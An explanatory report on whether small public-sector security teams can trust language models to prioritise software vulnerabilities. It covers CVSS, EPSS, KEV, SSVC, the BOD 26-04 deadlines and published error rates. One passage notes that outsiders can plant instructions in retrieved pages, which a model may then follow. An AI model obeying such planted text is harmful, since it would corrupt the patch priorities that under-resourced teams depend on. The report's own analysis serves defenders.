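# Trusting AI-generated vulnerability triage in under-staffed public sector security teams

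## What must a public security team decide, and why can it not keep up?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. Vulnerability triage means deciding which of an organization's vulnerabilities to fix now, which to fix later and which to leave. Vendors and researchers publish thousands of vulnerabilities every month, and for each one that affects a system in use, somebody has to choose between installing the vendor's patch, taking some other protective measure and waiting. A large company has a specialized team to make these choices, but in a town hall, a school district or a water utility they may fall to two or three people who also run the network.

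Public bodies have begun to hand part of their security work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can read a vulnerability report and recommend a priority. In the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, a survey by the association of US state chief information officers and a consulting firm, 23 of the 51 state security chiefs who answered said they already used generative AI in their security operations. Another 21 planned to within a year, and only one had no plans. The question covered all security operations, so the number using it for triage is presumably smaller. How much of the job a small team could safely delegate depends on what decisions the job involves, which following a single flaw can show.

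### One flaw, from disclosure to closed ticket

Microsoft published 137 vulnerabilities on its monthly patch day in May 2026. The security company Rapid7 (2026) highlighted CVE-2026-41089, a programming error in Netlogon, the Windows service that checks log-ins across a network. An attacker who exploits it gets the highest system privileges on the domain controller, the server that controls who can log in to everything else. The vulnerability's severity score was 9.8 out of 10. Microsoft knew of no attacks using it, but Rapid7 advised anyone responsible for a domain controller to prioritize the fix.

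Suppose the news reaches a county office with two IT staff, and one of them opens a ticket. She first has to find out whether the flaw affects the county. That is easy for Netlogon, since almost any Windows office network has a domain controller. It is much harder when the flaw is in a component that a supplier built into a tax or permit system, because the office may have no list of what that system contains.

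She then has to judge the risk to the county's own network. A domain controller normally sits behind the firewall, so an attacker would first need access to another machine, perhaps through a phishing email. That is a reason to wait, but whoever controls the server is close to controlling the whole network, so waiting is also risky. She can't look up the answer in a public database, because none of them describes the county's network.

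The two staff members must also decide when to install the patch. Installing it requires restarting the server, during which people may be unable to log in, and patches occasionally break something. The staff also have 136 other Microsoft flaws from that day to consider, so moving this one up the list moves others down. If one of the county's servers is a legacy system, one that its maker no longer supports or that nobody can readily update, there may be no patch to schedule. The staff must then choose a mitigation, a measure other than a patch that lowers the risk, such as restricting which machines may connect to the server.

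Before closing the ticket, someone has to confirm that the patch was installed on every domain controller, including the spare in the other building, and decide whether the flaw was open long enough to justify looking for signs of a break-in. A sensible decision to wait can also become reckless within days if attackers start using the flaw.

A team can give a vulnerability too low a priority (wrong deferral) or too high a priority (wrong escalation). Wrong escalation takes up an evening and delays other work. Wrong deferral can let attackers compromise the network, and the team sometimes has very little time to correct it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI research agent found on its own. Google's threat analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within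 seven. An office that installs patches once a month would, on average, have been too late.

### What the public scores and lists leave out

Several free public resources can help security teams make these judgements, but much confusion comes from using one of them for a purpose better served by another.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier with a short record describing one known vulnerability. It is meant to ensure that a vendor, a scanner and a county technician all refer to the same flaw. The identifier doesn't show how dangerous the flaw is, whether attackers use it, or whether the organization has the affected product. Some flaws become known before they have a CVE number. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) describes a flaw in the website software WordPress that its finders announced before it had one. Attackers were exploiting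 it by the following week.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a severity score from 0 to 10. It measures how bad a flaw would be in general if someone exploited it. Under version 3.1, still in wide use, an analyst answers eight questions. Five concern the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The other three concern the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a fixed numerical weight. Where the damage stays within the component, the formula is:

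- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × the product of the weights for network reach, complexity, privileges and user action
- Score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place (a flaw with no impact scores 0)

CVSS scores are calculated exactly, but from answers that are matters of opinion. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) compares scores from VulDB, a company that issues CVE records, with those of US government analysts. For CVE-2026-8112, the two agreed on five answers out of eight. VulDB rated all three harms low (a weight of 0.22 each), while the government analysts rated them high (0.56 each) because the record listed nothing that would limit the damage. Exploitability comes to 2.84 either way, but impact comes to 3.37 with VulDB's answers and 5.87 with the government's, so the same flaw scores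 6.3 or 8.8. In the severity bands that Singapore's cybersecurity agency uses in SingCERT's *Security Bulletin 22 April 2026* (2026), 6.3 is "medium" (4.0 to 6.9) and 8.8 is "high" (7.0 to 8.9). A team that patches everything rated high and leaves the rest for later would patch this flaw if it used the government's score and postpone it if it used VulDB's.

Even a severity score that everyone agrees on leaves out how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw and where the affected machine sits in the network. The Netlogon flaw scores 9.8 whether it is on a county's only domain controller or on a test machine. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, makes the now standard complaint that teams also need data on exploitation, asset exposure and business impact before they can set priorities.

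The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a CVE somewhere in the world in the next 30 days. Its maintainers publish an estimate for each CVE every day. An estimate of 0.02 means a 2% chance. EPSS doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do or how likely one is in a particular county.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Its great advantage for a small team is that it is short. SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA added about 19 entries a month over three years, and never more than 32 in one month. But CISA can add a flaw only after an attacker has used it and someone has noticed. The catalog is also far from complete. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that pools CISA's catalog with several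 others, shows 674 newly listed vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026. At 32 a month, CISA could have supplied at most 256 of those. The other catalogs may accept weaker evidence, but a flaw's absence from KEV is still a poor reason to think it safe.

Unlike all of these, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree developed at Carnegie Mellon University, produces an action. In CISA's general version, a team answers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the organization's mission and the public's well-being depend on the system. The answers lead to Track (fix it in the normal update cycle), Track* (the same, but watch it closely), Attend (fix it sooner than normal) or Act (fix it as soon as possible, with leadership involved). Somebody still has to supply the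 answers, and if forty vulnerabilities all come out as Attend, the tree doesn't help the team choose among them.

### Deadlines under BOD 26-04

Since June 2026 one version of such a tree has had legal force in part of the US government. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, sets repair deadlines from four factors:

- whether untrusted people can reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet
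- whether the vulnerability is in the KEV catalog
- whether an attacker can reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them
- whether a successful attack gives partial or total control

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, from the Carnegie Mellon center that works on SSVC, lists all sixteen combinations. They fit into a square:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
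|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. A forensic check means examining the machine for signs that an attacker has already accessed it.

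The permission to wait is new. Under the previous directive, according to the security vendor Tenable, every KEV entry had to be fixed within 14 days if the CVE was recent, or six months if it was older. Tenable says the "next upgrade" tier covers vulnerabilities that meet none of the four risk criteria. CISA's table is a little more lenient, since a flaw that gives an attacker total control can also wait, provided it is unlisted, unexposed and hard to automate.

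The deadline for fixing a flaw depends heavily on whether the internet can reach the affected machine. For an automatable flaw that gives total control and is not yet in KEV, the deadline is three days if the machine is exposed and 60 days if it is not. CISA publishes the answers to the other three questions for every CVE, so an agency must work out only exposure for itself. If it forgets a firewall rule that exposes a machine, it can record a 60-day deadline for a flaw that should be fixed in three.

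The table also has no column for how important the machine is. The Netlogon flaw can illustrate this, though Microsoft published it a month before the directive existed. On the day it was published, the flaw was not known to be exploited. The county's domain controller is not on the internet, but an attacker who exploited the flaw would have total control of it. Under the table, the deadline would be 60 days if attackers could automate the attack and the next upgrade if they could not. Rapid7 told people to prioritize the same flaw. I don't think either the directive or Rapid7 is simply mistaken. Rapid7 was considering what a domain controller is for, which the directive's four questions do not cover. If the flaw later entered KEV, the deadline would drop to 14 days, or to three with a forensic check.

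These deadlines bind only federal civilian agencies. They do not cover national security systems, certain military and intelligence systems, or any state, county, city or school district. Contractors must follow the directive only if their contract requires it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. A notice from FedRAMP (2026), the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, requires providers of those services to adopt matching rules by December 7, 2026. The directive is advice for everyone else. CISA (2026) recommended its approach to "any organization" in the bulletin announcing the directive, and AFCEA, a defense and communications association, reports that the agency "strongly encouraged" state and local partners to adopt it.

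A small office that took up the encouragement would find the shortest deadlines in the table very hard to meet. They count calendar days, including holidays and weekends, so if CISA lists a flaw on a Friday afternoon, the county's two technicians would have to work that weekend. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says the deadlines are shorter than those of most mature enterprises. Where a forensic check applies, CISA's accompanying guidance sets some deadlines in hours. As Inside Privacy summarizes it, staff should define the extent of the problem within two hours of the KEV listing, secure evidence from memory and apply the patch within 24 hours, and produce a forensic report by the end of the third day.

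### How many there are

Quinlan (2026), in *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*, cites figures from Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that supports state and local governments. Rose put the number of vulnerability disclosures at about 4,274 in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026, and estimated that about 90 percent of disclosed vulnerabilities are not practically exploitable.

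Even if a team took only five minutes to read and assess each vulnerability record, October's disclosures would take about 1,420 hours, or a month of full-time work for nearly nine people. The 90 percent estimate helps less than it seems to, because someone has to identify which records make up the 90 percent. No county runs more than a small fraction of the listed products, so a team that could filter by product would have far fewer records to read. To do that, it would need an accurate inventory of the county's products and an accurate public list of the products each vulnerability affects.

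Other counts also show a rise, though the exact numbers differ. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by November 13. A separate tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. These totals already exceed the full-year forecast of 65,632 that Gamblin (2026) gave in a May update, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, after raising the earlier forecast by half. Gamblin also expected 5,784 CVEs in October, but the Center for Internet Security's figure for that month is almost three times as high.

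Poleg (2026), in *Software vulnerabilities published per month*, points out that a CVE count measures reporting activity, which rises with the number of people looking for flaws and the number of organizations allowed to issue records. Both have grown. Software has not worsened enough in a year to explain the increase in CVEs. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the current volume to AI-assisted searching. The best-known project of that kind, Anthropic's Glasswing, gives selected organizations a powerful model for finding flaws in their software, but VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs up to November 9, about half a percent of the year's total. The rest comes from many researchers and companies running AI tools over code.

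The new records also include serious vulnerabilities. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities from notable organizations in June 2026, roughly three and a half times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced the model behind Glasswing.

It is less clear whether the danger has grown along with the paperwork. VulnCheck finds that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4 percent, but because the total has doubled, so has the number exploited. Google's analysts, who count more narrowly, found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The team therefore has more to read and more vulnerabilities that it must not miss.

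### Who is there to read them

Staffing and funding have not kept up. The NASCIO and Deloitte survey, sent out in late October 2025, drew answers from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. In it, 16 percent of state security chiefs reported a budget cut, up from none two years earlier. The share reporting a budget increase of 6 percent or more fell from 40 to 22 percent. Inadequate staffing was among the top five barriers for 41 percent, and legacy infrastructure was for 65 percent.

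Recruitment seems to have become easier. The share of chiefs who named a lack of available professionals as a top barrier fell from 50 percent in 2022 to 22 percent. NASCIO and Deloitte suggest that states can now find people but lack the posts or the budget to employ them. Only 22 percent of the chiefs said their staff had the skills the work requires, down from 47 percent in 2024. About three quarters of states keep vulnerability management entirely in-house, so the work falls mostly to existing staff.

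Local bodies are worse off than these states, which have budgets in the billions, though the evidence about local bodies is mostly second-hand. Not one state security chief was "very confident" in the cybersecurity practices of local governments, and 43 percent were "not very confident". *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) covers a survey of state chief information officers by NASCIO and the contractor GDIT. In that survey, 65 percent of the officers' budgets included money for protecting critical infrastructure run by state agencies, but only 31 percent included any for local governments and special districts. Mischa Beckett of GDIT described small water facilities with four or five employees, possibly none of them with a background in IT, so even "under-staffed security team" overstates what they have.

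Outside help has also declined. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gave many local bodies warnings and assistance, began charging for membership after its federal funding stopped. The share of states that turn to it when they have an incident fell from 57 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026. According to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026), technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing Congress in November 2026 to reauthorize the federal grant program for state and local cybersecurity.

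The UK's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported in January 2025 that one in three cybersecurity roles in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. This figure is older than the ones above, but those do not count vacant posts.

### What NIST stopped supplying

For years, small teams could rely on analysis by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which lists every CVE, and its analysts aimed to "enrich" each record with their own severity score and a structured list of affected products. Other governments have relied on this work too. Singapore's weekly bulletin draws its list of vulnerabilities from the database and refers readers there for any missing scores.

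On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. Submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but the backlog kept growing (NIST, 2026). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference the same day, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (*NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

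NIST now prioritizes three groups of CVEs (The Hacker News, 2026): those in the KEV catalog, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical, such as programs that run with elevated privileges. All other CVEs and the backlog from before March 2026 stay in the database without a date for enrichment. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitting organization has already given one, and its analysts re-examine a changed record only if they learn that the change materially affects their earlier work. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE, which NIST will schedule "as resources allow".

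The criteria make sense for a federal agency but fit a county less well. Windows will always qualify, so the Netlogon flaw would have had its full record. But a county also depends on software that few federal offices have reason to buy, such as programs for school timetables, parking permits or property tax. A flaw in such a product may get no enrichment until it appears in KEV, by which time someone has already been attacked. NIST concedes that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE".

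Without the product list, a scanner can't match a record to the county's inventory, so the filter that would have cut 17,000 records down to a readable number misses flaws. An independent score, like the one that moved CVE-2026-8112 from medium to high, is often missing too. VulnCheck counted about 10,000 vulnerabilities from 2025 that still had no score from anyone in April. CISA's answers on exploitation, automation and control remain available for every CVE, but they help only a team that already knows the CVE concerns it. For the rest, the county's technician has only what the submitter wrote, usually a few sentences of technical English.

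## How does a language model turn a vulnerability record into a priority?

A language model produces text in response to other text. It cannot inspect a network without connected tools, and its training ended before anyone published this month's vulnerabilities. The program using the model must therefore supply the relevant details of a new flaw and the affected machine in the prompt, the text it sends to the model along with the question.

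An imaginary council with two IT staff runs a public web portal where residents pay bills and upload documents. The council has adopted the deadlines in CISA's BOD 26-04, although the directive doesn't bind it. A new two-sentence CVE record describes a flaw in the portal's upload component that lets a remote attacker run code.

### From scanner finding to ticket

The process usually begins with a scanner, a program that works out which software versions a machine is running and matches them to public vulnerability records. Many CVE records no longer list the affected products since NIST cut back its analysis. Without that list, the scanner may not flag the portal, in which case the flaw never reaches the model and no later step can make up for the omission. Scanners also raise false alarms. Some suppliers fix a flaw in an old version of a component without changing the version number, and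 the scanner goes on reporting it.

A program then fetches the CVE text. The council's record leaves out whether an attacker needs an account on the portal. A technician might notice the gap and ask the supplier, but a model may fill it with whatever is typical of upload flaws, in a sentence that looks just like one based on the record.

Two sentences contain little information, so many systems also search for related documents, such as the supplier's advisory, and add them to the prompt. Researchers call this retrieval. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that retrieval was the most active area of research.

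Retrieved pages can be wrong, even about the rule the council is trying to apply. *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) reprints the directive's table on a security vendor's blog. In one stored copy of that guide, four rows that should cover flaws outside the KEV catalog are labeled as covering flaws inside it. The table therefore gives deadlines of both 14 and 60 days for a KEV flaw that is on an exposed machine, cannot be exploited automatically, and gives attackers partial control. The correct deadline is 14 days, so a model that used the 60-day row would wrongly defer the flaw.

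Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) errs in the opposite direction by applying the three-day deadline with a forensic check to every KEV flaw that gives total control. In CERT/CC's table, such a flaw gets 14 days if the machine is unexposed and attackers cannot automate the attack. A search for the directive's deadlines might well return both pages.

Retrieval also lets outsiders plant instructions for the model if they can edit a page that the system fetches. The model may follow those instructions because it receives instructions and evidence as one stream of text.

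The program should also add the council's inventory entry for the machine, which lists its purpose, its owner and whether the public can reach it. If the entry is out of date, the model will base the priority on details that are no longer true.

The way the program assembles this information into a prompt can also change the answer. One study that Ullah and colleagues reviewed examined vulnerabilities in batches and found that severity judgements shifted with the product and the other reports in the batch. The model might rate the portal flaw as urgent on its own but as middling in a prompt with 39 worse flaws. That is tolerable if the council wants a ranking, but a repair deadline shouldn't depend on which other reports are in the prompt.

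The reply may be wrong, or it may be right but supported by an invented fact. Sending the same prompt twice can also produce two different verdicts. Finally, a program turns the reply into a ticket with an owner and a date. This step can introduce an error even when the model's judgement is sound, for instance if the program attaches the ticket to the test copy of the portal instead of the live one.

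A ticket's deadline can also become outdated. Tenable explains that under the directive, a deadline shortens as soon as CISA adds the flaw to KEV and lengthens if the organization takes the machine off the internet. After either change, the ticket will still show its original deadline unless something recalculates it.

### Three ways to divide the work

Designers of these systems have to decide how much of the judgement to leave to the model. In the simplest design, the model assigns the priority itself. The prompt contains the record, perhaps some retrieved pages and a description of the portal, and the model replies with a priority such as "urgent" and a paragraph of reasons. A small team could set this up in an afternoon. The model can also consider facts that official forms have no field for, such as the role of a domain controller in the Netlogon case.

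The technician gets a label and a paragraph explaining it. The model generates this paragraph too, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the label. Ullah and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, none of which tested with human analysts whether such explanations are usable. If the technician doubts the label, she has to redo the triage herself, because the paragraph does not show whether a mistake came from the record, the inventory or the model.

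In another design, the model answers a few narrow questions, and an ordinary program applies a fixed rule to the answers to compute the priority. For the portal, the questions would be the four in BOD 26-04. The program can require the model to quote the passage behind each answer and to reply "unknown" when there is none. The technician can then check four short answers against their sources. If the deadline is wrong, either at least one answer is wrong or the rule does not suit this machine.

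The design's main weakness is that a false answer can produce the wrong deadline even when the program applies the rule correctly. The program also can't consider anything the rule omits. BOD 26-04, for example, omits the importance of the machine.

Little of the job needs a language model when this design is applied to BOD 26-04. A program can look up KEV status in CISA's catalog, and the council has to supply the exposure answer. CISA says it publishes the other two answers for every CVE through its Vulnrichment program, but *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* (Verma and Hindman, 2026) puts the program's coverage at under half. Verma and Hindman work for Securin, which sells a competing data service, and their figure counts all published CVEs, so old records may account for much of the gap. If they are even partly right, the model still has the modest task of proposing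 those two answers where CISA has not supplied them.

In the remaining design, a statistical score such as EPSS ranks the vulnerabilities, and the model explains the ranking but cannot change it. Anyone can check the EPSS score against the published one. The explanation is less reliable, because a model given a CVE description and a score of 0.02 can write a convincing account of why attackers would ignore the flaw without any information on how EPSS produced that score. The technician should treat the explanation only as a summary of the vulnerability. The ranking also uses no information about the council.

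Scores can also change quickly. Verma and Hindman tracked Securin's own risk index for CVE-2026-10520, a flaw in Ivanti's Sentry gateway, and it rose from 0 to 9.16 in 72 hours as evidence of attacks came in. An explanation written on the first day would have been badly out of date by the third.

These designs can be combined. A council could use the rule to set deadlines and EPSS to order tickets with the same deadline, and use the model only to fill in unanswered fields and write plain-language summaries. In some research systems, one model call gathers evidence, another proposes a score and a third checks it. According to Ullah and colleagues, this gives analysts intermediate results to examine, but each added component can also fail.

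The reason to have the model fill in fields is that a person can easily check its work. It is unclear whether this design is also more accurate, because the studies rarely compare designs on the same task. Only seven of the 23 studies dealt with ranking what to fix first, while nine dealt with assessing severity. Ullah and colleagues conclude that analysts should use current systems to gather evidence and should not let them score or rank vulnerabilities on their own.

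### The portal flaw under BOD 26-04

Suppose that the portal flaw is not in KEV, that anyone on the internet can reach the portal, that attackers can automate the attack, and that success gives them total control. CERT/CC's table then sets a deadline of three days. Changing one answer at a time gives the following:

| Answer changed | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 3 days |
| The public cannot reach the portal | 60 days |
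| Attackers cannot reliably automate the attack | 14 days |
| Attackers gain only partial control | 14 days |
| CISA has added the flaw to KEV | 3 days and forensic check |

A model could understandably get any of these answers wrong. For example, if residents must confirm their identity by post before they can upload a file, attackers probably cannot automate the attack, and the council has 14 days. The CVE record can't include that identity requirement, because it is part of how this council set up its portal.

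The official wordings of the question about control differ. CERT/CC defines total impact as total control over "the behavior of the software" with the flaw, or disclosure of everything on the system. CISA asks about control of "the vulnerable asset". An attacker who takes over the portal program but cannot break out into the rest of the server has total control by CERT/CC's wording and arguably partial control by CISA's. The council would have three days if the control is total and 14 if it is partial. A prompt that asks only for "technical impact" doesn't specify which definition to use, so the team should choose one and put it in the prompt.

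KEV status should be easy to determine, but a model answering from general reading could confuse it with the exploitation categories in the older SSVC tree. That tree distinguishes flaws with no known exploitation, flaws with a published demonstration of an attack, and flaws under active attack. Under the directive, Verma and Hindman note, the only question is whether the flaw is in KEV. A published demonstration now matters only indirectly, as a hint that attackers could automate the attack. If a model answered "yes" to the KEV question because of one, it would send the two technicians to do a forensic check that the directive does not require.

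Some errors change the outcome more often than others. Across all sixteen rows, a change in KEV status always changes the outcome. A change in either exposure or automation alone does so in six of eight cases, and a change in technical impact does so in five. Those five include all four cases where the machine is exposed, but only one of the four where it isn't. A model that is unreliable at telling partial from total control would therefore do little harm across the council's internal machines, but would get the deadline wrong every time it made that mistake on the portal.

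Changing an answer from the safer option to the more dangerous one never lengthens a deadline. A program can therefore treat "unknown" as the dangerous answer, which may wrongly escalate a flaw but will not wrongly defer it. This creates extra urgent work, however, and a team of two can't handle that for hundreds of tickets.

The number of tickets that will be urgent in practice is uncertain. According to Tenable, CISA found in an initial analysis at one large civilian agency that about 1 percent of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day category, while over 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. Those shares probably depend on how much of an organization's equipment faces the internet, and they are reliable only if the questions about exposure are answered correctly.

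### Why exposure must come from the inventory

The record for the portal flaw refers to a "remote attacker", which means that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network. The phrase doesn't indicate whether a stranger has a network path to this particular machine, though a person or a model could easily take it to mean that the machine is exposed.

Suppose the council has two copies of the portal, the live one and a test copy that only staff can reach. Both have the same flaw, CVE record, EPSS score and KEV status, but the live portal has a deadline of three days and the test copy has 60. Even a more capable model could not tell them apart from information about the vulnerability alone, because the missing fact is about the council's network. CERT/CC likewise treats exposure as a property of the asset and the other three answers as properties of the vulnerability.

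CISA also leaves it to the asset's owner to determine exposure. Verma and Hindman point to the KEV catalog entry for the Ivanti flaw, where CISA instructs agencies to evaluate each asset's internet exposure when setting the deadline. Securin sells software for tracking exposure, which gives Verma and Hindman a commercial reason to stress the point, but CERT/CC's definitions support it.

A model that receives no inventory data will probably label a machine called "public web portal" as exposed, and for the live portal that will be correct. The dangerous cases are machines whose names don't indicate exposure, such as a test server that a contractor opened to the internet two years ago and forgot to close. CERT/CC's definition of exposure doesn't depend on where a machine is located, so a public portal in a supplier's data center also counts as exposed.

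The directive requires federal agencies to keep this information current. According to Inside Privacy, they must continuously identify and tag every asset that outsiders can reach. CISA's bulletin (2026) adds that agencies must keep CISA's external scanning in place and confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter. A council with two technicians could do a smaller version by listing all its public addresses and checking the list from a connection outside its own network.

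The council doesn't have to send its list of reachable machines to an AI company. That list is sensitive, and Ullah and colleagues name the loss of privacy from sending sensitive material to hosted models as one barrier to using them. If the model only fills in fields, a program on the council's own server can add the exposure answer afterwards.

Even with a perfect inventory, deadlines can be too long for flaws on machines just behind the exposed ones. The portal probably relies on a database server that the public can't reach directly. Any flaw on that server gets the longer deadline for unexposed machines, even though an attacker who takes over the portal can reach the server. Verma and Hindman illustrate this with CVE-2026-8855, a flaw in IBM's web server software, and CVE-2025-53779, a flaw in Kerberos, the system Windows uses to confirm identities. They say the directive would defer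 both, though attackers could use one to get in and the other to take over the network.

They overstate the web server's priority, since every flaw on an exposed machine has a deadline of 60 days or less. The Kerberos flaw on an internal machine could wait 60 days or until the next upgrade. A model given both findings and a map of the network might identify the connection between them, which a rule that evaluates one CVE at a time cannot do.

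### What governments use

Governments have announced a lot of AI-assisted vulnerability work, but most of it involves finding flaws or sorting reports of them, which happens well before a council decides what to patch.

CISA obtained full access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the Glasswing project, in about the second week of June 2026. A week later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the White House had not yet set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model. The article does not show that CISA has used it to set anyone's patching priorities.

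The larger project is Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. The Treasury Department hosts it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) quotes a White House statement of July 14, 2026 that Gold Eagle had already "begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities.

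The executive order behind the clearinghouse called for it to coordinate scanning, validate flaws and prioritize the distribution of patches. CISA's fact sheet a month after the launch described a narrower role. According to the summary in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), the software takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, a platform for coordinating disclosure and repair with the makers of the affected software. CISA presents this as a supplement to organizations' existing vulnerability management.

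A spokesman for the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs VINCE told Cybersecurity Dive that the platform would use automation and AI to "analyze and prioritize reports" for CERT/CC's staff. This prioritization determines which newly found flaws CERT/CC's analysts look at first, but it would not help the council decide whether to patch its portal before its payroll server.

The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed in August had several doubts about the program. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, said that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts to run a program this large, so reports could wait weeks or months. Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will keep reporting flaws directly to software makers. A central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would also be an obvious target for attackers. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor,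 saw no need for the program and wanted the government to restaff CISA.

Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, saw a use for the system. He thought telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it was an important job for government. That would help a small council more than a faster intake system would. Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The White House has said that the system is operating, but that doesn't provide a baseline.

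The same executive order directs the federal government to widen state and local bodies' access to AI-enabled cyber tools, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. Some states already use AI for other security work. In StateTech Magazine's *Wyoming CISO Uses AI to Speed Cyber Defense* (2026), Wyoming's security chief, Miguel Penaranda, describes a system that detects malicious behavior on computers and isolates the affected machines. It covers the state government and many local bodies. Wyoming also uses AI to find connections between records from its computers, networks and firewalls.

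Those tools look for attacks in progress, which is a different task from deciding which flaw to repair before an attack. Many of the state security chiefs who told NASCIO and Deloitte that they use generative AI may mean that they use it to look for attacks. Penaranda's view that AI gives defenders an advantage is an experienced official's opinion, published in a magazine owned by CDW, which sells IT products to governments.

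## How often are AI priorities wrong, and in which direction?

Language models have done poorly in most published tests of triage. Depending on the model and the task, they gave the wrong priority or severity level, or no usable answer, for between 30 and more than 80 percent of vulnerabilities. They mostly erred by rating vulnerabilities too high. Almost all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may overstate the errors of current models. The tendency to rate too high is likely to outlast these error rates, because it comes partly from the vulnerability reports, which a better model can't change.

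### Priorities for a leisure center and a power company

In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested the design in which a model answers narrow questions and a program applies a fixed rule. They gave four inexpensive models the text that a collection of public databases held on each of 384 CVEs, and asked the four SSVC questions about each one. SSVC's decision tree maps the answers to Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

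One of those questions is how much the organization's mission and the public's well-being depend on the system. The answer varies by organization, so the prompt named an employer: a country's only electricity company, a supermarket chain or a small town's leisure center. The researchers set the correct answers for these at high, medium and low, respectively, and took those for the other three questions from CISA's Vulnrichment data. Each model produced 41,472 outcomes across twelve styles of prompt, with three runs of each.

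| Model | Right | Wrongly escalated | Wrongly deferred | No usable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.5% | 18.6% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6% | 43.4% | 4.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.5% | 28.7% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.7% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% |

These shares follow from the counts in the paper's appendix. The percentages printed beside those counts divide each model's figure by the total for all four models, so they are easy to misread. The 44 percent printed for Gemini is its share of the four models' combined correct outcomes, while its accuracy was 53.5 percent. The paper's introduction also misattributes Claude's 26,590 wrong escalations to DeepSeek.

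All four models were less accurate than a program that always answered Track would have been. The reference answers were Track for 78.6 percent of outcomes, so such a program would have scored 25 percentage points higher than Gemini. It would also have been useless, because it would have deferred every flaw that needed attention. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a triage system is worth having.

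Of the 8,532 outcomes that should have been above Track, Gemini, the most accurate model, wrongly deferred 5,113, or 60 percent. Claude wrongly deferred only 810, but only because it escalated nearly everything. It reached Act, the most urgent outcome, 62 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the reference answers.

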